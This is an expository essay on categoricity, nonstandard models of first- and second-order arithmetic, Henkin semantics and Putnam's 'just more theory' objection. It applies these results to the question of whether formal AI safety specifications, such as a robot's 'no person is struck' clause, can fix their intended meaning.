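# Categoricity, second-order logic and the "just more theory" objection: can a formal specification fix its own meaning?

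## Formal specifications, models and unintended interpretations

A formal specification is a set of sentences in a formal language that states what a system must do or avoid. Engineers write specifications this way so that they can use a program or a mathematical proof to determine whether a system complies. But the sentences are strings of symbols, and the same string can be true under many assignments of meaning. Model theory, the branch of logic that studies formal languages together with such assignments, has exact results on how far a set of sentences can narrow down the assignments that make it true.

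Whether axioms can single out one structure depends on the logic. In first-order logic, "all" and "some" range only over objects, and no first-order axioms for arithmetic single out the structure of the natural numbers. In second-order logic, they also range over sets of objects and relations between objects. The second-order axioms for arithmetic are categorical, which means that all their models share one structure, provided that "all sets" covers every set of objects. The philosopher Hilary Putnam doubted that categoricity could fix what words refer to. He argued that anything added to fix the reference is "just more theory", as open to reinterpretation as the original sentences. This dispute in the philosophy of mathematics and language bears directly on proposals to prove that an AI system is safe, because every such proof starts from a specification.

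### What a formal AI specification is

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of proposals called guaranteed safe AI, which combine a safety specification, a world model and a verifier. The specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable, and the world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings. The verifier produces a certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. Their example is the requirement that an AI system never take an action that may plausibly cause harm to a human. This becomes a formal specification once someone formally defines harm and causation, and they think neither is easy to define. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists among its research areas methods for building systems guaranteed to meet their specifications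 and for verifying that they do.

Specifications in current use are more modest. *EAST* (2026), which deals with safety tests for robots and other embodied systems, represents the requirements as a set of predicates φ₁, φ₂, …, each either true or false, and counts a violation if any is false. One predicate requires the force of a physical interaction to stay at or below a fixed maximum. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety property for agents that run on large language models as a formula φ of temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "until". The notation π ⊨ φ means that a plan π, a finite sequence of actions, satisfies the formula.

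All these formulas are built from atomic predicates, and *Agents as Software* (2026) points out that the domain of interest determines what those predicates are. Somebody has to connect predicates such as "person" or "struck" to the world, perhaps through a sensor or a hand-written program, because logic doesn't do this. *Agents as Software* describes recent work in which users state a predicate in ordinary language and a language model evaluates whether it holds of a record of the agent's behaviour. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) makes the connection an explicit part of the specification, as a map from each state of the world and each event to the relevant facts about it.

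A more familiar problem is that a formula may not express what its authors wanted, even when everyone interprets the symbols as they do. This is common. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of language models' translations into a formal planning language were semantically correct, though they give most of their main findings the lowest grade of certainty. Even a perfect translation would still be open to unintended interpretations.

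### Languages, structures and truth

A first-order language has variables, logical symbols with a fixed meaning ("not", "and", "all", "some", the identity sign), and a signature. The signature is a set of names, predicates and function symbols that have no meaning until a structure assigns them one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* defines a structure as a non-empty set, the domain, together with a function that interprets each symbol in the signature. The function assigns a member of the domain to each name, a subset of the domain to each one-place predicate, a set of ordered pairs to each two-place predicate, and so on.

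Truth in a structure is then defined step by step, starting with the simplest formulas. "Person(x)" is true of an object if the object belongs to the set that the structure assigns to "Person". "Not φ" is true when φ is not, and "φ and ψ" is true when both parts are. "For all x, φ" is true when φ is true no matter which member of the domain x stands for. A structure is a model of a set of sentences if every sentence in the set is true in that structure.

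Whether an interpretation is a model of a sentence depends on the facts as well as on the meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* gives the example "He is killing all of them", which is neither true nor false until someone explains who "he" is and what "them" covers. Suppose "he" refers to Alfonso Arblaster and "them" to the pigeons now in his loft. If Arblaster kills all those pigeons today, this interpretation is a model of the sentence today but not tomorrow, when the pigeons will already be dead.

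A specification's intended interpretation is the assignment of meanings that its writers have in mind. Together with the facts, this assignment yields a definite structure. If the system misbehaves, the specification is false when read as intended, so that structure is not a model of it. A deviant model is a structure that makes all the specification's sentences true but is not the one that the intended interpretation yields.

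### A robot, two people and two crates

Suppose a robot works in a room that contains two people, a and b, and two crates, c and d. The specification uses the predicates "Person", "Crate" and "Struck", and its authors mean the last to hold of whatever the robot strikes. It has four clauses:

1. There are exactly two persons.
2. There are exactly two crates.
3. Nothing is both a person and a crate.
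4. No person is struck.

In symbols, the first clause is ∃x∃y(x ≠ y ∧ ∀z(Person(z) ↔ (z = x ∨ z = y))), the second has the same form, and the fourth is ∀x(Person(x) → ¬Struck(x)). The domain consists of the four objects a, b, c and d.

In the actual world, the robot strikes a. On the intended interpretation, "Person" stands for a and b, "Crate" for c and d, and "Struck" for a alone, so the first three clauses are true and the fourth is false. If "Person" instead stands for the crates and "Crate" for the people, with "Struck" unchanged, all four clauses are true. There are still exactly two "persons" and exactly two "crates", with no overlap, and "Struck" applies to neither of the "persons", c and d.

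The swapped reading meets the definition of a model, even though nobody would deliberately read the specification this way. A verifier that relied on a world model with the same swap would certify a robot that had just hit someone.

There are other readings like it. If "Struck" stands for a alone, the first three clauses allow six ways to divide the four objects into two "persons" and two "crates". Three of the six leave a out of "Person", and the fourth clause is true in each of them. If "Struck" may also stand for anything, there are 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 ways to interpret three predicates over four objects, and the four clauses exclude all but 24. Only four of the 24 let "Person" stand for a and b.

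### The push-through construction

A very simple fact of model theory lies behind all this. Take any structure, and any one-to-one map π from its domain onto some set, possibly the same set in a different order. Then carry every assignment along the map:

- a name that referred to an object m now refers to π(m);
- an n-place predicate now holds of ⟨π(m₁), …, π(mₙ)⟩ exactly when it held of ⟨m₁, …, mₙ⟩ before;
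- a function that took m₁, …, mₙ to m now takes π(m₁), …, π(mₙ) to π(m).

In *Structure and Categoricity*, Button and Walsh (2016) use the term "push-through construction" for building a new structure from an old one with a map that pairs off their objects and preserves everything the language can express. The two structures are isomorphic, so the same sentences are true in both, but words refer to different things wherever the map replaces one object with another.

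The proof is by induction on the length of formulas. An atomic formula keeps its truth value because the new assignment copies the old one along π. An identity x = y keeps its truth value because π never sends two different objects to the same one. The truth value of a negation or conjunction depends only on the truth values of its parts, so it is also preserved. For the universal quantifier, suppose φ holds of every object in the old domain. Every object in the new domain is the image of an old one, so by the induction hypothesis φ holds of it too. The converse follows in the same way.

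*Determinacy of Reference, Schematic Theories, and Internal Categoricity* (Ludușan 2018) gives an example from the solar system. "Mars is a planet" is true on the usual meanings of the words. Now suppose we swap Mars with its moon Phobos. If we change only the name, so that "Mars" refers to Phobos, the sentence becomes false, because Phobos is not a planet. But the construction also changes the predicate, so that "is a planet" applies to Phobos and to all the planets except Mars. The sentence is then true again, as is every other sentence that was true at the start. Putnam used permutations like this one to ask what, if anything, fixes reference.

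This result differs from the robot case. Pushing the intended interpretation of the robot's specification through the map that swaps a with c and b with d makes "Person" stand for c and d, "Crate" for a and b, and "Struck" for c. The fourth clause, which was false under the intended interpretation, is still false. Push-through preserves falsehood as well as truth, so it cannot by itself make true a specification that the robot has violated. The swapped reading does make it true, because it changes what "Person" and "Crate" stand for but leaves "Struck" standing for a.

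| Structure | Person | Crate | Struck | Clause 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended interpretation, robot strikes a | a, b | c, d | a | false |
| The same, pushed through the swap | c, d | a, b | c | false |
| Intended meanings, had the robot struck c | a, b | c, d | c | true |
| Swapped reading, robot strikes a | c, d | a, b | a | true |

The last two rows show where the swapped reading comes from. If the robot had complied and struck crate c instead, all four clauses would have been true with the words as intended. Applying the swap to the structure for that case gives exactly the swapped reading. The swapped reading is therefore a model from a world in which the robot complied, applied to the world in which it did not.

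Putnam (1977), in *Realism and Reason*, applies the same pattern to an entire ideal theory of the world. He picks a model of the theory with as many objects as the world has, maps those objects one-to-one onto the pieces of the world, and uses the map to fix what the predicates stand for. The theory is then true of the world. Only the number of objects has to match. Since the robot's specification has a model with four objects, any four objects can be made into a model of it, regardless of what the robot does to them.

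That holds if every predicate can be reinterpreted. Fixing the interpretation of one predicate sometimes makes a difference. Suppose "Struck" must apply to exactly the things the robot really strikes, and the robot strikes three of the four. Any two things chosen as "persons" then include at least one that was struck, so no reinterpretation of "Person" and "Crate" can make the fourth clause true.

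### Same structure, different structure

Some deviant models are isomorphic to the intended interpretation but have other objects in the roles. If the robot did strike crate c, so that the specification is true as intended, then applying the swap to the whole intended interpretation, including moving "Struck" to a, gives another model with the same structure but the wrong things under "Person". Adding clauses in the same vocabulary cannot exclude this model if those clauses are true as intended, because isomorphic structures agree on every sentence. Ludușan notes that the permutation argument extends easily to other logics, so changing the logic does not obviously help either.

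Other deviant models differ in structure from the intended one, and extra clauses can rule these out. The 24 models of the robot's specification fall into three groups: six in which nothing is struck, twelve in which one "crate" is, and six in which both are. There are also models with a fifth object that is neither person nor crate, since no clause limits the total. If we add that there are exactly four things and that exactly one of them is struck, all the remaining models are isomorphic, so the specification is categorical. It still has twelve models over the original four objects, and in ten of them "Person" stands for a pair other than a and b.

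Clauses can always fix a structure up to isomorphism if it has finitely many objects and predicates. This is harder for infinite domains. First-order arithmetic, for example, has models with nonstandard numbers, which can't be reached from zero in finitely many steps.

How much each sort of deviance matters depends on the subject. Button and Walsh recall an observation by the philosopher Paul Benacerraf about two ways of treating the natural numbers as sets. John von Neumann's version makes 2 the set {∅, {∅}}, where ∅ is the empty set, and Ernst Zermelo's makes it {{∅}}. The choice makes no difference to arithmetic because the two progressions are isomorphic, so mathematicians can concern themselves with structure alone. A safety specification must also pick out the right objects. If it settles the structure of the room but leaves open which two of its occupants are the people, it gives a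 and b no protection. Differences of structure, on the other hand, may be welcome. A useful safety rule should hold in rooms with three people or thirty, much as the axioms of group theory, in Button and Walsh's example, apply by design to many different mathematical structures.

Someone writing a formal specification can try to exclude deviant models by adding more clauses in the same language, or by moving to a stronger logic with second-order quantifiers over sets and relations. Another option is to add grounding axioms, which are meant to tie a word to the world. For example, an axiom might require that "Person" hold of whatever causes a particular sensor to respond. But such an axiom introduces new words, such as "causes" and "sensor", that also need an interpretation.

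## First-order arithmetic has many models, second-order arithmetic has one

The robot's room contained only four objects, and two extra first-order clauses were enough to fix its structure. But software requirements often concern an infinite domain. In "the program halts at some step t", for example, t may be any natural number. A specification with this clause needs axioms for the natural numbers, and those axioms can have deviant models too.

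### The first-order axioms

The standard first-order axioms for arithmetic bear the name of the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Their signature consists of a name 0, a function symbol S for "successor" (the next number), and function symbols + and ×. Six of the axioms are short, and each holds for all x and y:

1. S(x) ≠ 0
2. If S(x) = S(y), then x = y
3. x + 0 = x
4. x + S(y) = S(x + y)
5. x × 0 = 0
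6. x × S(y) = (x × y) + x

The numeral for 3 is S(S(S(0))), and "x < y" abbreviates ∃z(x + S(z) = y).

These six axioms have a very simple deviant model. Add one extra object ∞ to the natural numbers, let ∞ be its own successor, and let any sum or product that involves ∞ equal ∞, except that ∞ × 0 = 0. All six axioms are true in this structure. To exclude it we need the principle of induction, which in first-order logic takes the form of a schema, a template that yields one axiom for every formula φ(x) of the language:

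[φ(0) ∧ ∀x(φ(x) → φ(S(x)))] → ∀x φ(x)

Let φ(x) be the formula S(x) ≠ x. It is true of 0 by the first axiom, and if it is true of x, then it is true of S(x) by the second. Induction then gives S(x) ≠ x for every x, which rules out ∞ because ∞ is its own successor.

Peano arithmetic consists of the six axioms and every instance of the schema. It has infinitely many axioms, though a program can list them. The schema covers only sets of numbers that some formula defines. Formulas are finite strings, so there are only countably many of them (we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on). There are uncountably many sets of natural numbers, so most of them have no induction axiom.

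### A number greater than 0, 1, 2 and so on

The compactness theorem is the standard tool for finding the models that the induction axioms fail to rule out. According to the theorem, a set of first-order sentences has a model if every finite subset of it has one. This follows from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which there is a formal proof of a contradiction from any set of first-order sentences that has no model. The proof is finite, so it uses only finitely many of the sentences, and those sentences alone have no model.

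Now add a new name c to the language of Peano arithmetic, together with infinitely many new sentences:

c > 0, c > S(0), c > S(S(0)), …

Any finite part of the enlarged theory contains only finitely many of the new sentences, so there is a largest number k that appears in them. The ordinary natural numbers, with c standing for k + 1, make that finite part true. By compactness, the entire theory has a model. In this model, c refers to an object greater than 0, 1, 2 and every other number that we can reach from zero in finitely many steps. If we drop the name c, we still have a model of Peano arithmetic that contains this nonstandard number. Thoralf Skolem constructed such models in 1934.

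A model that contains one nonstandard number c contains many others. Peano arithmetic proves that every number except 0 has a predecessor, so the model also contains c − 1, c − 2 and so on, without ever reaching 0. Together with c, c + 1, c + 2 and so on, these form a block ordered like the integers. The number 2c exceeds c by more than any finite amount, so it belongs to a higher block, and the block containing c + c/2 (rounded down) lies between them. There is no lowest or highest block of nonstandard numbers. Stanley Tennenbaum proved that no program can compute addition in a countable nonstandard model of Peano arithmetic.

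Induction excludes ∞ but not c because no formula defines the model's set of standard numbers, the ones reachable from zero. This set contains 0, and it contains S(x) whenever it contains x. If a formula φ defined it, the schema would yield ∀x φ(x), and c would have to be standard, which it isn't. The schema has axioms only for sets that formulas define, so it lacks the one that would exclude c.

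### Models of every infinite size

First-order arithmetic also does not determine how many numbers there are. By the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, as Button and Walsh state it, a countable first-order theory with an infinite model has a model of every infinite size. So Peano arithmetic has a model with as many "numbers" as there are points on a line. Models of different sizes can't be isomorphic, because an isomorphism pairs off their objects one to one, so no countable first-order theory with an infinite model is categorical.

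Nonstandard models remain even if Peano arithmetic is strengthened with every first-order sentence that is true of the natural numbers. Logicians call the result true arithmetic, and nobody could write it down, since no program can list its sentences. The compactness argument still applies because it needed only that the natural numbers, with a suitable choice of c, make each finite part of the theory true, and the natural numbers make all of true arithmetic true by definition.

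Considering only countable models does not help either. Meadows (2013), in *What Can a Categoricity Theorem Tell Us?*, cites the result that true arithmetic has as many countable models as there are real numbers, no two of them isomorphic. He calls this "particularly disappointing", since mathematicians and philosophers almost universally believe that arithmetic is about a single structure. The same first-order sentences are true in all these models, so no sentence in that language can distinguish them.

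The additional sentences do, however, exclude every model in which a false sentence about numbers comes out true, and Peano arithmetic has such models.

### A program that halts only at a nonstandard step

A program can search through all the possible proofs from the axioms of Peano arithmetic, one after another, and halt if it finds a proof of 0 = S(0). The language of arithmetic can describe this search, because whole numbers can encode proofs and the successive states of a computer. In particular, it has a formula H(t) that is true of a number t exactly when the search halts at step t. For any particular number n, Peano arithmetic proves H(n) by calculation if the search halts at step n, and ¬H(n) if it doesn't.

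We assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, so the search runs for ever. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so it does not prove ∀t ¬H(t). We can therefore add the opposite claim, ∃t H(t), without creating a contradiction. By the completeness theorem, the enlarged theory has a model, in which the axioms of Peano arithmetic are true and so is the sentence "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent".

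Some object t in the model satisfies H. It can't be a standard number, because Peano arithmetic proves ¬H(n) for each standard number n, and every theorem is true in the model. So the search "halts" in this model, but only at a nonstandard step, which no real computer running the program would reach.

A specification that combines Peano arithmetic with the clause "the search halts at some step" is therefore false on its intended reading but still has a model. We could exclude this model by adding the true sentence that Peano arithmetic is consistent. But the same argument then applies to a program that searches for contradictions in the strengthened theory, and it applies again after every further addition, as long as the axioms are consistent and a program can list them. True arithmetic would end the series, but no program can list its axioms.

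Some programs that run forever do not raise this problem. If a program's only instruction is to repeat itself, Peano arithmetic proves that it never halts, so no model of Peano arithmetic satisfies the clause that it halts. The problem also does not arise when the clause sets a fixed bound, as in "The search halts before step 1,000,000". Peano arithmetic proves that every number below 1,000,000 is one of 0, 1, 2, …, 999,999, so no nonstandard number can make the clause true.

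Clauses with "never" also avoid this problem. If "the program never halts" is true in some model of Peano arithmetic, then the program does not halt at any standard step in that model. The theory proves the correct answer for each of these steps, so the real program never halts either. The same holds for "the program never issues the command to strike", as long as each step of the program is determined by calculation. Nonstandard numbers cause the problem in clauses that require something to happen at some step but set no limit on when.

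### Proving a clause and assuming it

None of this casts doubt on ordinary proofs in arithmetic. Whatever follows from the axioms is true in all their models, including the natural numbers. If a verifier proves from Peano arithmetic that a program halts at some step, the program does halt after finitely many steps. The nonstandard models only limit what can be proved, since a theorem has to hold in them too.

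An assumption has no such protection. Suppose an engineer's world model includes the assumptions that a monitoring program will halt at some step and that the power goes off when it does. A verifier can correctly derive that the power goes off at some step. But if the monitoring program is the search, it never halts and the power stays on for ever. A consistency check would not reveal the problem, because the assumptions are consistent with Peano arithmetic. Finding a model for a list of assumptions shows only that they are true in some structure, which may not be the intended one.

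The difference matters for a specification because its clauses are requirements, and stating a requirement doesn't prove that the system meets it. Nonstandard models are not a problem if a verifier derives the clause from a true description of the program. But if the verifier shows only that some model satisfies both the clause and the axioms, that model may be nonstandard.

### Dedekind's "alien intruders"

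Richard Dedekind encountered the extra elements decades before Skolem. *Dedekind's Analysis of Number* (Sieg and Schlimm 2005) traces his work on the natural numbers through manuscripts from 1872 to 1878. He published the result in 1888 in the essay *Was sind und was sollen die Zahlen?* ("What are numbers and what should they be?"). A critic named Keferstein thought the essay's central notion was dispensable, and Dedekind explained in a letter of February 1890 why it was needed.

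*Philosophical Uses of Categoricity Arguments* (Maddy and Väänänen, 2023) describes how Dedekind imagines a sequence N with a first element and a function φ that takes each element to the next. N could be part of a larger system S, with additional elements to which φ also applies. Dedekind asks how to remove these "alien intruders" from S so that only N remains. He rejected as circular the proposal that an element belongs to N if we can reach it from the first element by applying φ a finite number of times, because a definition of number can't rely on the notion of a finite number. Sieg and Schlimm note that, in modern terms, the intruders are nonstandard elements.

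Dedekind solved this problem with the notion of a chain. A subset K of S is a chain if φ(x) is in K whenever x is. He then defined N as the intersection of all the chains that contain the first element. Suppose S consists of the natural numbers and two intruders p and q, where φ takes p to q and q back to p. S and the set of natural numbers are both chains that contain the first element. The second excludes p and q, so the intersection does too. The definition doesn't use the word "finite". Dedekind told Keferstein that this had been "one of the most difficult points of my analysis".

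Joyce (2005), in *Notes on Richard Dedekind's Was sind und was sollen die Zahlen?*, lists the four conditions under which Dedekind called a system N "simply infinite":

- φ takes every member of N to a member of N;
- N is the intersection of all chains that contain its first element;
- the first element is not the successor of anything in N;
- φ never takes two different elements to the same one.

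Sieg and Schlimm reorder and slightly reword these conditions to get the five axioms that Peano published a year later. Dedekind started from 1, whereas the axioms above start from 0, but this doesn't affect the argument.

### The second-order induction axiom

In second-order logic a single axiom does the work of the chain condition and replaces the entire first-order schema:

∀X[(0 ∈ X ∧ ∀x(x ∈ X → S(x) ∈ X)) → ∀x(x ∈ X)]

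To derive induction from Dedekind's condition, suppose that X contains 0 and the successor of each of its members. Then X is a chain that contains the first element. Every number belongs to all such chains, and therefore to X.

On the full semantics, the variable X ranges over every subset of the domain, whether or not a formula defines it. One of those subsets is the set of standard numbers. It contains 0 and the successor of each of its members, so by the axiom it is the whole domain, and there are no intruders. (Second-order logic also has Henkin models, in which X may range over only some of the subsets, and there the intruders can return.)

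Second-order Peano arithmetic consists of this axiom and the first two axioms for S. It needs no axioms for + and ×, because Dedekind showed how to define both from the successor function. Compactness no longer applies. If we add c > 0, c > S(0), c > S(S(0)) and so on, each finite part of the theory still has a full model, but the whole theory has none.

### The proof that all full models are isomorphic

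Dedekind's theorem, in modern terms, is that any two full models of second-order Peano arithmetic are isomorphic. Let the first model have domain N, zero 0 and successor function S, and let the second have N′, 0′ and S′. We need a function ψ that pairs off the members of N with those of N′, takes 0 to 0′, and takes S(x) to S′(ψ(x)) for every x in N. Maddy and Väänänen sketch the proof with an induction in each of the two models, and the full proof has four steps.

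1. Construct ψ piece by piece. For each n in N, look for a function that is defined on the numbers from 0 to n, takes 0 to 0′, and takes S(t) to the S′-successor of its value at t whenever t < n. Let A be the set of all n for which exactly one such function exists. A contains 0, since the only function of this kind takes 0 to 0′ and does nothing else. If A contains n, we can extend the function for n to S(n) in exactly one way, because the conditions dictate its value at S(n). So A also contains S(n). *Induction in N, applied to the set A*, shows that A is the whole of N.

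2. Join the pieces. Let ψ(n) be the value at n of the function for n. The function for S(n) agrees with the function for n as far as n, because there is only one function for n. It follows that ψ(S(n)) = S′(ψ(n)) for every n. This step uses no induction.

3. Show that ψ reaches every member of N′. Let B be the set of its values. B contains 0′, which is ψ(0). If B contains ψ(x), it also contains the successor of ψ(x), which is ψ(S(x)). *Induction in N′, applied to the set B*, shows that B is the whole of N′.

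4. Show that ψ never takes two numbers to the same value. Let C be the set of all x in N that share their value with no other number. Every number except 0 is a successor (*induction in N, applied to the set that contains 0 and all successors*), so ψ takes every number except 0 to a successor in N′. Since 0′ is not a successor, C contains 0. Now suppose that C contains x and that ψ(y) = ψ(S(x)). Then y is not 0, so y = S(z) for some z, and ψ(z) and ψ(x) have the same successor. Hence ψ(z) = ψ(x), so z = x and y = S(x), which means that C contains S(x). *Induction in N, applied to the set C*, shows that C is the whole of N.

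So ψ is an isomorphism. The first step also relies on elementary facts about the order of the numbers, which Dedekind had proved earlier in the essay, again by induction. Joyce gives a shorter ending. He repeats the first two steps in the opposite direction to get a function χ from N′ to N. Applying ψ and then χ gives a function from N to N that takes 0 to 0 and respects successors. The identity function on N does the same, and by the first two steps only one function can. So χ undoes ψ, and by the same argument ψ undoes χ.

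The proof fails for first-order arithmetic. Let N be the ordinary natural numbers and N′ a nonstandard model of Peano arithmetic. The first two steps work, and ψ takes each natural number to its counterpart among the standard members of N′. The third step fails because B contains 0′ and the successor of each of its members but not the nonstandard element c. The first-order schema has no induction axiom for B, since no formula in the language of arithmetic defines it. If we exchange the two models, the first step fails instead. No function of the required kind exists for a nonstandard n, so A contains only the standard numbers.

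Both A and B depend on how one model relates to the other. A, for example, is the set of numbers in N for which there is a certain function into N′. The vocabulary of arithmetic has no terms for a second model or for functions between the two, so the proof needs an induction axiom that holds for sets in general.

Dedekind allowed any things that we can consider "from a common point of view" to form a set, without restriction. Maddy and Väänänen report that the dangers of this became clear to him in 1903, and that he hesitated to allow a third edition of the essay. In their view the theorem itself is not at risk, because the chains it involves are all subsets of N and can be selected from the set of all such subsets.

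### What follows for the halting clause

Isomorphic models make the same sentences true. Sieg and Schlimm find a rough argument for this in Dedekind's essay, where he observes that every theorem about one simply infinite system carries over to any other. All full models of second-order Peano arithmetic therefore agree on every arithmetical sentence. If first-order Peano arithmetic is consistent, "the search halts at some step" is false in all of them. A clause of the form "this program halts" is true in a full model only if the program really halts, which is the clause's intended meaning.

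However, second-order logic with full semantics has no complete proof system. Meadows quotes the philosopher of mathematics John Mayberry on the real numbers, which also have a categorical second-order theory. Mayberry observes that every sentence about them or its negation follows from the axioms, but no formal system can prove all the truths. The same is true of the natural numbers. The second-order axioms exclude every deviant reading of the halting clause, but a verifier may still be unable to determine whether the clause is true.

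### Unique up to isomorphism

Categoricity does not guarantee that a theory has any models. If two clauses of a specification contradict each other, the specification has no models, so it is trivially categorical. Dedekind knew that he had to show separately that simply infinite systems exist. He told Keferstein that without such a proof one could always doubt whether the concept was free of contradictions. He argued that his own realm of thoughts is infinite, since for every thing s that he can think of, there is the further thought that s can be an object of his thinking. Joyce sees no mathematical merit in this argument and holds that the existence of an infinite set should be an axiom, as it is in modern set theory.

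When a categorical theory has a model, it also has others with the same structure but different objects. For example, the even numbers 0, 2, 4 and so on satisfy all the second-order axioms if "successor" means "add two". In this model the numeral for 27 refers to 54. "Plus" keeps its usual meaning, but "times" must mean half the usual product, since the numerals for 2 and 3 now refer to 4 and 6, and the numeral for 6 refers to 12. Mathematicians call the natural numbers "unique up to isomorphism", meaning that the axioms fix everything except differences of this kind.

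That is enough for arithmetic, as Benacerraf argued from the two ways of treating numbers as sets. Dedekind had a similar view. He obtained the natural numbers by taking any simply infinite system and disregarding everything about its elements except how φ orders them. Maddy and Väänänen explain that he needed the categoricity theorem to justify this procedure, because the theorem shows that the choice of system makes no difference.

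The robot's specification is about particular objects, so it matters which of several isomorphic structures it describes. As Meadows notes, the complete first-order theory of any finite structure is satisfied only by structures isomorphic to it. Suppose we have a complete description, in the same vocabulary, of the four-object room on a day when the robot strikes one crate and nothing else. This adds nothing to the specification with the two extra clauses. If the robot strikes person a instead, the description is still true under the swapped reading.

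Adding names doesn't help. Suppose we name each of the four objects and state which names belong to persons, which to crates and which to the crate that was struck. This increases the number of models over the original four objects from 12 to 24, one for each way of assigning the names to the objects, and "Person" stands for a and b in only four of them.

Second-order logic doesn't rule out the swapped reading either. A map that exchanges the people with the crates takes each set of objects to another set of objects, so any second-order sentence that is true before the exchange is also true after it. Second-order induction rules out models of arithmetic with nonstandard numbers because their structure differs from that of the natural numbers, but the swapped reading has the same structure as a room in which the robot did as it was told.

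## What the phrase "all subsets" presupposes

Dedekind's proof applies the induction axiom to certain sets, such as the set of values of ψ, so it works only if the variable X in the axiom ranges over those sets. The full semantics guarantees this. But a specification contains only the sentences, and the same sentences also have Henkin models, in which X ranges over only some subsets of the domain.

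### Full and Henkin semantics

Both interpretations start from an ordinary structure, with a domain D and an assignment of objects, sets and relations to the signature. On the full semantics, as defined in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Second-order and Higher-order Logic* (2007), ∀X φ is true in the structure if φ is true no matter which subset of D the variable X stands for. A variable R for n-place relations may stand for any set of n-tuples of members of D. The domain determines what its subsets are, so nothing more needs to be specified.

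On the semantics that Leon Henkin introduced in 1950, a structure has an additional part: a collection of subsets of D and, for each n, a collection of n-place relations on D. ∀X φ is true if φ is true of every set in the collection. The collection can't be arbitrary, because it has to make all the comprehension axioms true. There is one such axiom for every formula φ that does not contain X:

∃X∀u(X(u) ↔ φ(u))

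The formula may mention particular objects in the domain and particular sets in the collection, and it may quantify over sets. Comprehension therefore puts every set that such a formula defines into the collection. A full model is a Henkin model whose collection contains every subset of the domain.

In the robot's room, comprehension puts all 16 subsets of the four objects into the collection. The formula u = x ∨ u = y defines the set of any two objects x and y, and similar formulas define the other subsets. Comprehension likewise yields every subset of any finite domain. In an infinite domain, a formula can't list the members of an infinite set one by one, so comprehension guarantees such a set only if some formula defines it in another way.

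### The set that goes missing

Under Henkin semantics, second-order logic is in effect first-order logic with separate variables for objects, sets and relations, so the compactness and Löwenheim–Skolem theorems apply to it. The compactness argument used for first-order arithmetic then shows that second-order Peano arithmetic has a Henkin model containing a nonstandard number c.

The induction axiom is true in this model, so the model's collection can't contain the set of standard numbers. If X ranged over that set, the axiom would exclude c. Dedekind's proof fails at its third step, much as it does for first-order arithmetic. When we try to match the ordinary natural numbers with this model, the set B of values of ψ is the set of standard numbers. X does not range over B, so the induction axiom doesn't apply to it.

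We might expect comprehension to supply the missing set, since Dedekind did find a definition of the numbers that excludes intruders. In second-order logic, his definition is that x belongs to every set that contains 0 and the successor of each of its members:

∀X[(X(0) ∧ ∀y(X(y) → X(S(y)))) → X(x)]

Dedekind's formula is also true of c, because "every set" now covers only the sets in the collection, and the only one of those that meets the condition is the whole domain. The set that comprehension yields for the formula therefore includes the nonstandard elements.

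Other Henkin models, called ω-models, have only the standard numbers but lack some sets of them. They can differ on sentences about sets, but sentences that quantify only over numbers have the same truth value in all of them. The clause "the program halts at some step" can therefore get the wrong truth value only in models with nonstandard numbers. The search for a contradiction in first-order Peano arithmetic is no longer an example of this, because the second-order axioms and comprehension together prove that it never halts. But a program can instead search for a contradiction in the second-order axioms and comprehension. If they are consistent, the search runs for ever, and by the same argument as before there is a Henkin model in which it "halts" at a nonstandard step.

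### Why no further axiom can require a full range

Suppose we add a sentence σ that is meant to guarantee that X ranges over every set of numbers. If σ is true of the natural numbers with all their subsets, then the axioms and σ together have a Henkin model. By the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, they also have a countable Henkin model, which contains only countably many sets. By Cantor's theorem, an infinite domain has uncountably many subsets, so most of them are missing from this model even though σ is true in it. By compactness, the same sentences also have a model with nonstandard numbers. The argument works for any such σ, and for an infinite list of sentences.

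The sentence "for every collection of numbers, there is a set with the same members", or ∀X∃Y∀x(X(x) ↔ Y(x)), doesn't guarantee that a model includes all subsets. It is true in every Henkin model, however small its collection of sets, because X and Y both range over that collection.

A better idea is to require that there be more sets than numbers. We can express this by denying that any two-place relation R lists all the sets, where the nth set on R's list contains the numbers m for which R(n, m) holds:

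∀R∃X∀n∃m ¬(X(m) ↔ R(n, m))

Comprehension implies that no relation R lists every set of numbers. Given R, let X be the set of all m for which R(m, m) does not hold. For every n, X differs from the nth set on the list in whether it contains n, so X is not on the list. The sentence stating that no such R exists is therefore true in every Henkin model, including the countable ones. We can list the sets of a countable model from outside, but the relation that does so isn't in the model's collection of relations.

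Thoralf Skolem noticed the same thing about axiomatic set theory in 1922. Putnam's *Models and Reality* (1980) takes up Skolem's observation that a set can be uncountable "relative" to a model and still be countable. Adding variables for sets of sets doesn't help either, since those variables also need a range.

### Completeness or categoricity

The full semantics has no complete proof system, and the proof of this uses Dedekind's theorem itself.

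Let π be the conjunction of the second-order Peano axioms and the equations for + and ×. All full models of π are isomorphic to the natural numbers, so an arithmetical sentence σ is true exactly when π → σ is valid, meaning true in every structure on the full semantics. Suppose there were a proof system that proved every valid sentence and no others, and that a program could check its proofs. The program could generate all the proofs and print σ whenever it found a proof of π → σ. It would then print all the truths of arithmetic and no falsehoods, which no program can do, so there is no such proof system.

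Under Henkin semantics, a sentence is valid exactly when it follows in first-order logic from the comprehension axioms. A program can list those axioms, so Henkin semantics has a complete proof system.

| | Full semantics | Henkin semantics |
|---|---|---|
| Range of X | every subset of the domain | a collection that satisfies comprehension |
| Complete proof system | no | yes |
| Compactness theorem | fails | holds |
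| Models of second-order Peano arithmetic | all isomorphic | many different structures |

The usual rules of proof are sound under both full and Henkin semantics, so Henkin models give us no more reason to doubt theorems than the nonstandard models of first-order arithmetic do. Väänänen (2012) says in *Second Order Logic or Set Theory?* that a proof that also holds in the Henkin models establishes more than we needed.

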